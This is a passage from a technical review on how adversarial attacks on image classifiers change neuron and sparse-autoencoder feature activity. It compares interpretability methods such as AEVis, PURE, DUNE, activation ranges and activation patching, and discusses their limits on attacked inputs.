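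This fits the idea that an attacker adds up many small overlaps, but it isn't the only explanation. The attack-only group excludes neurons that count as important for the target class, so it also shrinks if a strong attack reproduces that class's usual activity more closely. The images for weak and strong attacks may also differ, because Bluff includes only successful attacks, and a weak attack probably succeeds on fewer and easier images. In the linear toy network, the best attack points in the same direction at every strength, so superposition alone doesn't predict that stronger attacks use fewer unrelated features.

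### What medians and cut-offs hide

A few extreme images can't distort a median, but for the same reason medians can miss an attack that activates different neurons in different images. Suppose an attack raises one neuron from 0 to 5 in four images out of ten and leaves it at 0 in the other six. The neuron's median is still 0. If the attack raises a second neuron in four of those six images and leaves it at 0 in the rest, its median is also 0. The map then shows neither neuron, although the attack raised one of them in eight of the ten images. Because each neuron's median is computed separately, the map can also show a pathway whose neurons are never all strongly active in the same image.

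The cut-offs favour neurons with large activations over neurons with large changes. A neuron that is always very active will stay in the top ten whatever the attack does, while one that rises from near zero to a moderate level may never appear. Many small changes are even easier to miss. In the earlier example of a layer with 100 features, the attacker made one feature look fully present by changing each of the other 99 by only 0.05. A list of the top five neurons could easily show none of these changes.

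Taking a neuron's largest activation in the image discards where it occurred. If a neuron responds to a cat's face in the clean image and equally strongly to the cat's feet in the attacked one, its importance is the same in both.

### Where the two pathways separate

Mengchen Liu, Shixia Liu and colleagues (2018) presented a similar tool, AEVis, before Bluff. Cao and colleagues later extended that paper under the same title. AEVis compares the critical neurons of clean and attacked images layer by layer. As in the later version, Liu and colleagues look for a small set of neurons that preserves the prediction. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimate each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the prediction, and solve a simpler problem for each layer.

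Their main example uses ResNet-101, which classified 96.3% of 1,000 clean images correctly but only 0.9% of the attacked versions. One of the machine-learning experts they worked with examined eleven panda images that the network misclassified as guenon monkeys after an attack. The measure of overlap was the cosine similarity between clean and attacked activity, averaged over the eleven pairs. It stayed near 1.0 through the early layers, dropped sharply at one layer, and then kept falling until it reached 0.

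At the layer where the similarity dropped, the largest difference was in a neuron that detects black patches resembling a panda's ear. It responded to the clean pandas but not to the attacked ones. In the next layer, a neuron for panda faces also failed to respond, which explains why the network no longer recognised a panda. To find out why it classified the image as a monkey, the expert compared an attacked panda with clean monkeys and found that a monkey-face neuron was highly active in the top right corner of the picture. That corner contained a dark strip between two bright ones, much like the markings on a guenon's face.

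Another network, VGG-16, classified the same attacked panda image as a beagle. A neuron for the beagle's black nose responded to the panda's black ear. A black patch is arguably a single concept, so an attack can exploit a shared neuron that isn't polysemantic.

These explanations of single images are convincing, but an expert chose the images and neurons and then looked for an explanation. The general shape of the similarity curve is also less informative than it looks, because the first layers have to respond similarly to two nearly identical images and a successful attack has to change the class scores at the end. AEVis adds the location of the drop and, in this case, its sharpness. High similarity also doesn't guarantee that the content is the same. In the fur-and-scales layer, the cosine similarity between clean and attacked activity is 0.98, even though the attack changed which readout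 is larger.

In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, also from 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues found critical neurons by a different method. They multiplied each neuron's activation by an adjustable number, its gate. For every image, they adjusted the gates over 30 steps to keep the network's prediction the same while pushing as many gates as possible to zero. In VGG-16, this kept 13.5% of the neurons on average. Turning off the most critical 1% of these in the full network cut its accuracy by about 34 percentage points, so the method finds neurons that matter for clean images.

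Wang and colleagues measured overlap as the correlation between the gates of two images in each layer. When an attack made the network classify a tabby cat as a car wheel, the attacked image's gates resembled those of the original cat in the lower layers. In the higher layers, they diverged from the cat's and came to resemble those of real car wheels. When the target was "tiger cat", the divergence was barely noticeable because the network uses much the same neurons for both kinds of cat. This overlap would exist even if every neuron had only one meaning.

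Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise attacked images by their gates. Such detectors are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best scores were about 0.92 for VGG-16, and the supplementary material gives 0.93 for ResNet-50 and 0.78 for AlexNet. These figures cover only targeted attacks with randomly assigned target classes. They left out untargeted attacks because those mostly change the prediction to a similar class, where the paths are hard to tell apart.

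A small set of neurons can preserve a prediction even if some of them played no part in the original computation. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) points out that removing a neuron can activate others that it had been suppressing. Suppose a neuron receives +1 from one input and −2 from another, so its ReLU outputs zero. If the search removes the second input, the neuron switches on and may be included in the "critical" path, although it was inactive when the full network processed the image.

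To test how many originally silent neurons a search could select, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a deliberately bad one that keeps silent neurons for as long as possible. When it kept a tenth of VGG-16, about 69% of the neurons it selected had originally been silent. The figure was about 8% for the method of Wang and colleagues with gates starting at 1, as in their own work, so most of the neurons in their path were originally active. But starting from random gates led further away from the originally active neurons. The result therefore depends partly on a setting unrelated to the image, and some of the difference between two such paths may come from the search.

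### Comparing attacked images with their new class

Another way to judge an attacked image is to compare it with clean images of the class the network now predicts. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) did this using what they call effective paths. Starting from the neuron for the predicted class, they keep the smallest set of incoming connections whose contributions (activation times weight) supply at least half of the neuron's value. They then repeat this for the neurons those connections come from, layer by layer, until they reach the input.

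Under this rule, the effective paths for the clean and attacked images in the fur-and-scales layer have no neurons in common. On the clean image, neuron 1 contributes 0.64 of the fur readout of 1.00, which is enough by itself. On the attacked image, neuron 2 contributes 0.70 of the scales readout of 1.18, which is also enough by itself. A map of active neurons would include both neurons for both images and so show complete overlap. The same activity can therefore show no overlap or complete overlap, depending on how one defines a pathway.

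Qiu and colleagues built the path of each class by combining the paths of all its training images that the network classified correctly. Even without an attack, the paths of two classes in LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, shared about half of their combined connections on average. The shared fraction was about 0.6 for the digits 5 and 8, which look alike, and averaged about 0.35 between 1 and the other digits.

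The fraction of an image's path that lies within the path of its predicted class was almost always close to 1 for clean test images, but mostly lower for attacked images. In AlexNet, a layer-by-layer comparison found the largest difference in the middle of the network, where the convolutional layers end. All the attacks in that comparison showed almost the same pattern.

This result and Wang and colleagues' finding that attacked images follow the target class's path in the higher layers can both be true, because the two studies use different reference points. An attacked cat image can produce activations closer to a car wheel's than to a cat's, but still not as close as those of a real car wheel image. Neither measurement alone shows how much of the original image's pathway survives.

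Qiu and colleagues also traced paths from the network's second choice. Here the pattern reversed. Attacked images matched the class path better than clean ones did, because the second choice for an attacked image is often its true class. This suggests some of the original evidence remains in the network after a successful attack. A detector that combined both measurements reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.95 for untargeted attacks on LeNet, and 0.85 to 0.89 for most attacks on AlexNet and ResNet-50.

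Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve …*, studied the neurons that clean and attacked images share. They used a form of linear regression that tends to select few neurons to find which ones best predict a class on clean images. They repeated this on images that an attack had caused the network to misclassify as that class, and kept the neurons that appeared in both lists. In a DenseNet with 3,272 neurons trained on CIFAR-10, the shared set contained only 20 to 40.

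Granda and colleagues found that shared neurons can be used to tell clean images from attacked ones. With their strictest selection, a detector that used only the shared neurons was right 95%, 93% and 88% of the time for three kinds of attack, compared with 92%, 93% and 87% for one that used only the neurons that were not shared. Shared neurons would be useless for this if they did the same thing on both kinds of image, so a neuron can be relevant in both conditions and still behave differently in each. Counting shared neurons would not reveal this difference.

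The clean and attacked images differ in more than the attack. For example, a clean image of a cat is compared with an attacked image of a dog that the network now classifies as a cat, so the detector may pick up traces of the dog. Comparing each image with its own clean version would avoid this problem. Granda and colleagues also tested only attackers who did not know about the detector, and they note that attackers have adapted to defeat other defences. An attacker who knew about it could try to keep the 20 to 40 neurons within their usual range while changing others, so the accuracies probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice.

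### The same neuron, a different part of the image

The closest real parallel to neuron 1 is in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). They examined all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, rather than pathways like those in AEVis and Bluff, which they considered too intricate to extract and partly dependent on randomness in the computation. For each neuron, they enlarged its activation grid to the size of the image and marked where the activation exceeded a threshold. This shows where in the picture the neuron responds, which Bluff discards by taking the maximum activation.

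In one example, Li and colleagues studied a photograph of a cat that PGD had altered so that the network classified it as a dog. To find the vulnerable parts, they replaced one small patch of the clean image at a time with the same patch from the attacked image and recorded how far the probability of "cat" fell. The most vulnerable areas were around the face and feet. They then looked for neurons that respond to those areas and chose neuron 403, whose contribution to the prediction (its activation times its outgoing weight) barely changed under the attack.

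Neuron 403 responded to the cat's face in the clean image and to its feet in the attacked image. The same shift occurred in other cat images that the attack made the network classify as dogs, and the response moved from feet to face in dog images that it made the network classify as cats. Li and colleagues infer that the neuron detects faces in cats and feet in dogs, and that the attack switches it from one role to the other.

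If Li and colleagues are right, the neuron carries two concepts, and the attack replaces one with the other while barely changing the neuron's contribution. They chose this neuron because ranking neurons by how much their contribution changed would miss it. But the marked area shows only where the neuron responds, not what it responds to, so a single texture that the attack weakens in one place and strengthens in another could produce the same shift. They also picked the neuron because it fitted the vulnerable areas, so this example doesn't show how common such neurons are.

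In a group of 36 neurons that included neuron 403, the neurons responded to various parts of the clean cat, but on the attacked image all 36 responded to the feet and none to the face. In another network, trained to recognise places, an attack changed the classification from "operating room" to "clean room", and one neuron shifted from the surgeons' hands and the operating table to the surgeons' gowns.

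Li and colleagues also found the opposite case, in which the neuron changes but the part of the image stays the same. When an attack turned a plane into a car, neuron 476, which responds to plane wheels, became inactive, and neuron 214, which responds to car wheels, became active over the same wheels. A map of neurons would show a complete change, although the network was still using the wheels as evidence. Whether the feature changed depends on whether "plane wheel" and "car wheel" count as one feature or two, which can't be determined from the activations alone.

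### Counting SAE features on clean and attacked images

If mixed neurons are the problem, one solution is to compare SAE features instead. Gorton and Lewis did this for ResNet18, the kind of network in which they had also compared reconstruction errors. They counted the SAE features active at each stage (L0) on 100,000 clean images and on equal numbers of images attacked with the one-step method FGSM and with PGD. If attacks exploit interference, they reasoned, an attacked image should activate more features. These are the averages given by Gorton and Lewis:

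| Part of the network | Clean | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 (last) | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last stage, PGD raises the count from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack barely changes it. The effect of the one-step attack is largest near the input and fades with depth, whereas the effect of PGD grows. That is what one would expect if PGD, which adjusts the image repeatedly, can make errors build up from layer to layer. (The chart in the original paper exaggerated the differences because of a plotting bug, which Gorton and Lewis fixed in September 2025.)

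The counts also put a rough upper limit on the overlap. If all 126 features from the clean image stayed active under PGD, they would make up about 36% of the 351 features active on the attacked image. The real overlap could be much lower, because the counts don't show which features are active. The additional 225 features could also together contribute very little to the layer's activity, because an SAE feature counts as active however weak it is.

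A higher count doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents more features. An SAE learns its dictionary from ordinary images, and if an attack produces activity unlike anything those images produce, the SAE may need many ill-fitting directions to describe it. Activity that is simply larger than usual can also push more SAE features above zero. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activity before training their SAEs, but an attack can still make it larger afterwards. Counting features on images with random changes that shift the last stage as much as PGD does would help distinguish these explanations from interference.

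The one-step attack is a limited control because it usually fools a network less often than PGD does. If it succeeded on many of these images, an attack does not need a large increase in active features to work. If it mostly failed, the count in the last stage may have stayed nearly unchanged only because the network still represented the right class. Separate counts for successful and failed attacks would distinguish these explanations.

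Like the comparisons of neurons, these counts show only that the attack and the activity are correlated. The extra features may cause the wrong prediction, or they may be a side effect of whatever does cause it. A neuron can also be involved without changing, since neuron 1 supplies 0.48 of the 1.18 in the scales readout and its activity stays the same. Testing for causation requires altering chosen neurons or features and checking whether the prediction changes.

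## Methods that split mixed neurons into single-concept parts

An attack can change the feature driving a neuron from fur to scales while the neuron's activation stays at 0.80, so the activation alone doesn't reveal the change. If the neuron could be split into a fur part and a scales part, the attack would show up as a fall in one and a rise in the other. Some methods split a neuron by which upstream neurons drive it, others by which inputs activate it or how strongly it responds. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead describe the whole layer with learned directions. Researchers have developed nearly all of these methods on ordinary inputs, so much of what follows about attacks is inference.

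### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

Suppose a neuron responds to both cats and cars. It receives input from three neurons in the preceding layer, which respond to whiskers, headlights and rounded edges. Multiplying each upstream activation by its weight gives the contributions:

| | Whiskers | Headlights | Rounded edges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat photograph | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
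| Clean car photograph | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Attacked cat photograph | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The neuron's activation is the same in all three cases, but the contributions to it from the attacked cat image mostly resemble those from a car image.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) based a method on this idea. For each neuron, they took the 100 ImageNet test images that activated it most and calculated the contribution of every neuron in the layer below (its activation times the gradient). They then clustered these lists of contributions using k-means, which divides points into a preset number of groups, usually two here. The centre of each cluster represents one "virtual neuron". To interpret a new image, one calculates its contributions and finds the nearest centre. The attacked cat in the table is nearest to the car centre, at a distance of 0.7, compared with 2.1 for the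 cat centre.

PURE was tested on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. The test cropped each image to the part that the neuron responds to and compared the crops using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. After a good split, crops in the same group should look alike and differ from those in other groups. PURE did better on this test than an earlier method that clusters images by the activity of the whole layer, and almost as well as clustering the crops directly with another image model. The activity of the whole layer also reflects everything else in the picture. For a neuron that detects vegetation on the horizon, for example, the earlier method's grouping was affected by whether the image also contained boats or aeroplanes.

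An analyst could use PURE to label the concept a neuron represents in a particular attacked image. But k-means returns two groups even for a neuron with one meaning, and matching to the nearest centre gives a label even when neither fits. If an attack activated the example neuron entirely through rounded edges, the contributions would be equally far from both centres, so the analyst would need a rule for rejecting both labels. The virtual neurons are also only labels, so an analyst cannot switch off the car part and leave the cat part on.

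### Subunits that add up to the original neuron

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) turns the clusters into real units. It starts much as PURE does, by collecting the inputs that most activate a neuron and clustering the contributions from the preceding layer. The clustering method sets the number of groups automatically and leaves out ambiguous cases. DUNE then replaces the neuron with one subunit per group and divides each incoming weight among them. If one group depends on an upstream neuron clearly more than the others do, its subunit gets the whole weight. If several groups depend on it more than the rest, their subunits share the weight, and if no group stands out, all the subunits get equal shares.

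In the example, the cat subunit gets the whiskers weight, the car subunit gets the headlights weight, and each gets half of the weight for rounded edges:

| | Cat subunit | Car subunit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat photograph | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Clean car photograph | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Attacked cat photograph | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 |

Because the divided weights add up to the original ones, the subunits add up to the neuron's original total (before any function such as ReLU) for every input, including attacked ones. There is therefore no reconstruction error in which part of an attack could go unnoticed. This would also be true if DUNE had divided the weights at random, so showing that the subunits have clearer meanings requires separate evidence.

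Bağcı and colleagues tested this mainly on DINOv2, an image model. Their coherence score measures how similar the inputs that most activate a unit are to each other. Their prediction score measures how well a one-concept description of a unit predicts its activation over the whole set of images. They also replaced the layer's activity with each method's reconstruction and measured how accurately the model then classified images. These are some of their results:

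| Method | Coherence | Prediction | Accuracy | Variance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| TopK SAE | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% | 88.6% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78.3% | 57.2% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

DUNE leads by a large margin on coherence but only a small one on prediction. When three vision-language models rated the units' coherence instead, semi-NMF came first and DUNE second. Semi-NMF approximates a layer's activity as a sum of patterns, each present in a non-negative amount. It discards a lot of information here, but *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) reports that a version of it outperformed SAEs at steering language models. The paper also reports that related features reuse the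 same combinations of neurons, which is another reason two inputs can share neurons even when none of those neurons has unrelated meanings.

Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the subunits most responsible for a concept, such as "cake", in a captioning model. At several levels of removal, the captions kept more of the other concepts than when the researchers suppressed original neurons or SAE features. A defence against attacks needs this kind of selectivity.

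DUNE has limits that matter for attack analysis. Most subunits are at least slightly active on any input, and some have negative values, so an analyst can't compare a clean and an attacked image using a short list of active subunits. Subunits of different neurons can also represent the same concept. Most fundamentally, DUNE separates routes into a neuron, and these routes match concepts only if the upstream neurons have clear meanings. If the whiskers neuron also responds to loose wires, an attack that adds a wire-like texture will raise the cat subunit's activation. An analyst could split the whiskers neuron too and keep working backwards, but errors in the lower layers would then affect every split above them.

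### Ranking mixed neurons

Splitting every neuron takes time, so it would help to know which ones are worth the effort. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, rank neurons by how clearly their strongest responses fall into separate groups. For each neuron, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most, represent them with CLIP, and sort them into two to five clusters. They then calculate three scores:

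- $S$ is how well separated the clusters are.
- $Q$ is how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images.
- $D$ is how clearly each cluster matches one text description better than the next best.

Each score can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar compare it with values from randomised data and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is the chance level. The index is the product of these three numbers, $\hat{S}\,\hat{Q}\,\hat{D}$. A neuron at the chance level on all three has an index of 0.125, and a high index requires good evidence of every kind.

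In a ResNet-50, neurons in the last stage scored higher than those in the stage before it. To check that the clusters affect a neuron's activation, Gupta and Kumar took ten high-scoring neurons and replaced the patch that activated each one most with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range. A patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it significantly. They interpret this as causal evidence for the clusters, but the drop is odd for a neuron with two meanings, because patches in both clusters strongly activate it and swapping them should have changed its activation little. Perhaps the activation also depends on what surrounds the patch.

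Gupta and Kumar also calibrate $S$ against randomised data, which they describe as the same patches after random rotations of the CLIP space. Rotation preserves distances, so the clusters should be just as well separated afterwards, and every neuron should score about 0.5. Yet they report that $S$ distinguishes real neurons from randomised ones perfectly (an AUC of 1.000). Either the description or the calculation is probably wrong.

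The ranking is also unstable. Using 40 patches per neuron instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated at only about 0.42 with the original, and the values of $D$ from two text encoders correlated at 0.21. The index could still provide a rough shortlist of neurons to examine, but Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that it would miss neurons that mix concepts only at moderate activations. An attack that adds up many small changes may rely on those activations.

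### Several explanations for one neuron

Researchers often ask one language model to describe what activates a neuron in another. A single description of a mixed neuron tends to be vague, so *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) produces several. GPT-4o reads the texts that most activate the neuron and writes a broad explanation, which it then breaks into separate conditions, such as "activates when the # symbol appears in a comment". The method clusters conditions with similar wording and keeps one from each cluster. GPT-4o then rewrites each remaining condition over up to five rounds to better predict the neuron's activation. The method scores each description by the correlation between the neuron's true activations and those that another language model predicts from the description.

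Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B received about five explanations each, and those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B received between two and three. Rewriting raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in an early layer of Llama. The final averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A correlation of 0.5 means the predictions account for about a quarter of the variance in the real activations.

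The main comparison is between NeuronScope and the same method without the rewriting step. Both versions use several explanations, so the comparison shows that rewriting helps, but not that several explanations predict a neuron better than one. The number of explanations can also exaggerate how mixed a neuron is. One Llama neuron has separate explanations for the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), for towns known for an institution, and for all towns and cities, which are narrower and broader versions of one concept.

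An analyst could use NeuronScope's explanations as a list of candidate meanings for a neuron that an attack activates. NeuronScope doesn't determine which explanation applies to a given prompt, and none of them might apply if the prompt activates the neuron in a way that no ordinary text does.

### Concepts at different activation levels

The size of a neuron's activation may show which concept the neuron is representing. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, which introduced this idea, found that a neuron's activations for one concept roughly follow a bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts often have different centres. Overlap between the curves was lowest in the neurons that responded most strongly and highest in those that responded weakly. In GPT-2, the curves overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around the fifth or sixth layer. Suppressing a neuron only within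 one concept's range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than switching the neuron off.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, turned the ranges into probabilities. If $f_i(x)$ is how often concept $i$ produces an activation near $x$, and all the concepts are equally common, the probability that an activation of $x$ comes from concept $i$ is

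$$\pi_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_k(x)}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 60 on sports articles and 90 on business articles, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. An activation of 60 then has a 99% probability of coming from a sports article, while an activation of 75 is equally likely to come from either.

To remove a concept, Fereidouni and colleagues reduce each activation in proportion to this probability. In Gemma-2-2B, they tried to make the model fail on one class of news article without affecting the others. Accuracy fell by 35 percentage points more on the target class than on the other classes, compared with 10 points more when they switched whole neurons off. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by 0.4 with their method and by 16.9 with whole neurons switched off.

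They also found that the overlap between concepts varies widely from neuron to neuron. In some neurons, the activation curves for four news topics overlapped completely, while in others they were clearly separate. They measured this with a separability score that is 0 when the curves are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For the news topics, the average was 0.37 for the model's own neurons, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features, and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. The SAEs may score higher partly because a unit gets a 1 whenever all its activations come from a single topic, which can happen more easily for SAE features because they are inactive on most inputs.

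This approach can fail on attacked inputs even if the curves don't overlap. If interference adds 30 to the example neuron's activation on a sports article, the formula gives a 99% probability of business. In the fur-and-scales layer, neuron 1 activates at 0.80 on both the clean and the attacked image, so any method that uses only the size of the activation gives the same result for both. PURE and DUNE might still distinguish the two images if different upstream neurons drive neuron 1 in each case.

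### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

An SAE rewrites a layer's activity $h$ as a reconstruction $\hat{h}$ plus an error $e$. An attack can therefore change either part:

$$h(x') - h(x) = \left(\hat{h}(x') - \hat{h}(x)\right) + \left(e(x') - e(x)\right)$$

A comparison of SAE features covers only the first bracket. The error it omits may matter even though the TopK SAE in the DINOv2 comparison kept 88.6% of the variance, because variance is a poor guide to importance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split a language model's representation of a concept into a small component, with 6–7% of the variance, and a large remainder. Replacing the small component with that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced the remainder. If the part that an SAE leaves out is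 as influential as the small component, it could contain much of an attack's effect.

In open SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, a linear formula could partly predict the error from the layer's activity, so these SAEs omit some things systematically. Shi and colleagues also report that removing the error terms from a model built out of SAE features severely disrupted its behaviour.

### Splitting and absorption

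An SAE's features can be misleading even when its reconstruction is exact. One such fault, called absorption, makes it especially hard to compare clean and attacked inputs. Suppose a layer represents "animal" and "dog" with perpendicular unit vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$. Every dog is an animal, so the layer's activity is $v_1$ for an animal that isn't a dog and $v_1 + v_2$ for a dog. An SAE with the correct directions activates one feature for the non-dog animal and two for the dog.

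The loss penalises every active feature, so training can lower it by representing a dog with one feature instead of two. The second feature's direction can become $v_1 + v_2$, which reconstructs the dog by itself. The first feature's encoder can then subtract the dog signal, so that the feature stays off when a dog is present. Both reconstructions are still exact, but the penalty for the dog falls from 2 to 1. The SAE now has an "animal" feature that is active for every animal except dogs.

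Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat makes the layer add "dog" without changing "animal". The correct SAE would show one unchanged feature and one new one. In the SAE with absorption, "animal" switches off and "dog" switches on, so the clean and attacked images appear to have no features in common. This error can occur without superposition, since the two directions are perpendicular.

Absorption also occurs in trained SAEs. In one for Gemma-2-2B, a feature for words beginning with S did not activate on the word "short", and a feature specific to that word encoded its first letter instead. The average absorption rate in a larger set of SAEs was as high as 35%, though Shi and colleagues note that this figure depends on hand-picked thresholds and covers only a spelling task.

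Feature splitting, by contrast, makes one change look like many in a comparison. A wide SAE may replace a single feature with several narrower ones. Sometimes these reflect real distinctions in the network, but splitting can lower the loss even when there are none. In an example that Shi and colleagues take from Makelov and colleagues, artificial data had only two underlying features in 100 dimensions, yet a random dictionary of 1,000 directions had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. In GPT-2 small, at least ten SAE features together represented one yes-or-no property of a name's position. If an attack reversed that property, several features could change even though only one property had changed.

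A narrower SAE tends to merge features that often occur together, so it isn't a simple solution. If an attack strengthens one of these features and weakens the other, the merged feature might hardly change.

### Different seeds, and directions that are nearly random

Retraining an SAE from different random weights gives a somewhat different dictionary. For GPT-2, 94% of the features in one SAE had a counterpart in a second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are about 45° apart, so even matched features can differ considerably. According to other work reviewed by Shi and colleagues, the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the useful signal. The unstable features are mostly rare, but as a group they occupy much the same subspace each time. A change in a single unstable feature under attack is therefore weak evidence, but a change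 in the whole subspace may be repeatable.

DUNE gave more consistent results across three runs on the same data than the most stable SAE did (an average similarity of 92%, compared with 87%). This is expected because DUNE has no random starting weights, and it could still find the same wrong parts in every run.

A more serious doubt is whether the usual tests of SAEs depend much on what the SAEs have learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with versions that kept some parts random. In one version, every feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In another, the directions couldn't change at all. The table shows approximate results for Gemma-2-2B. The settings differ somewhat from row to row, and a dash means there is no directly comparable figure:

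| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random | Directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 | – |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | – |
| Editing one fact and preserving others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 |

Directions near their random starting points did almost as well as fully trained ones, but such directions can still change considerably in training. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. With over 70,000 features to choose from, that may be enough to learn a lot. The results with completely fixed directions are more informative. These SAEs explained much less variance and were worse at editing facts, but at one setting they matched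 ordinary SAEs at detecting concepts (0.70 for both), probably because a dictionary this large will contain some feature that happens to correlate with almost any concept.

High scores on these tests therefore don't show whether an SAE has found the network's own features. The paper presents its results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs in general. Shi and colleagues also cite a stricter test, which checks whether editing a few features can control a known circuit. On that test, SAEs with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

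SAEs are particularly weak at recovering rare features, which an attacker has no reason to avoid. In the paper's artificial data, when some features were much rarer than others, TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true features. The other three types recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common features.

### Why attacked inputs are a hard case

All these methods learn from clean data. PURE and DUNE use the routes by which ordinary images activate a neuron, activation ranges come from labelled ordinary text, and an SAE's dictionary contains directions that help reconstruct ordinary activity. An attack optimises an input without regard to these patterns, so it can produce combinations of activations that fit none of a method's categories, and most of the methods will still return the nearest one.

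SAEs also assume that few features are active at once, whereas attacks can add weak activity in many. The number of active SAE features in ResNet18's last stage nearly tripled under PGD. In the earlier example of 100 features in 20 dimensions, an attacker made one feature look present by slightly changing the other 99. An SAE that reads features by projection would receive the same interference as the network's next layer. It would probably show the target feature as strongly active but miss the 99 small changes, because they would fall below its threshold. This correctly describes what the next layer reads, but not how the attack produced it. Even a perfect decoder couldn't recover the 99 changes from the layer's activity alone, because it would have only 20 numbers for 99 unknowns.

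Including attacked inputs in the training data might give an SAE better directions for describing them. But it could learn the typical traces of one attack method instead of features the network uses, and then fail on a different attack.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that small changes to the input can also disrupt SAE concept readings.

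SAEs are the only one of these methods with published results on attacked inputs, including the feature counts by Gorton and Lewis. The main experiments on PURE, DUNE, NeuronScope and activation ranges use ordinary images or text. Gupta and Kumar alter images by swapping patches, but only to test what activates a neuron, not to cause misclassification.

Neuron 403, the ResNet18 neuron that seemed to switch from a cat's face to its feet under attack, would be a good place to start. PURE could group the routes by which clean images of cats and dogs activate it. If the attacked cat's contributions matched the group for dogs' feet, that would support the idea that the attack switches the neuron to its other role. If they matched neither group, the attack would be activating the neuron by a route that clean images don't. DUNE would first need to be extended, because it handles only linear layers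 and convolutions that cover one position at a time, and the last convolution in a ResNet18 covers a three-by-three square.

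## Intervention experiments: which shared components carry the attack

Even if PURE showed that dog-like input drives neuron 403 on the attacked cat, the neuron might still contribute little to the wrong prediction. Testing this requires changing the neuron's activity and checking whether the prediction changes. Activation patching does this by replacing the activity itself, whereas Gupta and Kumar's patches replaced parts of a picture to learn what activates a neuron.

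### Patching in two directions

To patch from a clean run into an attacked one, researchers:

1. run the network on the clean image and save every neuron's activation;
2. run it on the attacked image, but overwrite one neuron's activation with the saved clean value;
3. let the later layers compute as usual from there, and record the class scores;
4. repeat this for every neuron of interest.

Let $D$ be the score of the true class minus the score of the attacker's class. The patch effect is the share of the attack's damage that the patch repairs:

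$$\text{patch effect} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{attacked}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{attacked}}}$$

If $D$ is 6 on the clean image, −4 on the attacked image and −2 after the patch, the effect is 0.2. The prediction is still wrong because $D$ is negative.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying an attacked activation into the clean run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the two directions test different things. Patching clean activity into the attacked run shows whether that activity is sufficient to restore the right answer, while patching attacked activity into the clean run shows whether the clean activity was necessary for it.

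Suppose a network recognises pandas using an ear neuron and a face neuron, and an attack silences both. The results depend on how the network combines them:

| To recognise a panda, the network needs | Restore one neuron in the attacked run | Silence one neuron in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons | Still wrong | Becomes wrong |
| Either neuron | Becomes right | Still right |

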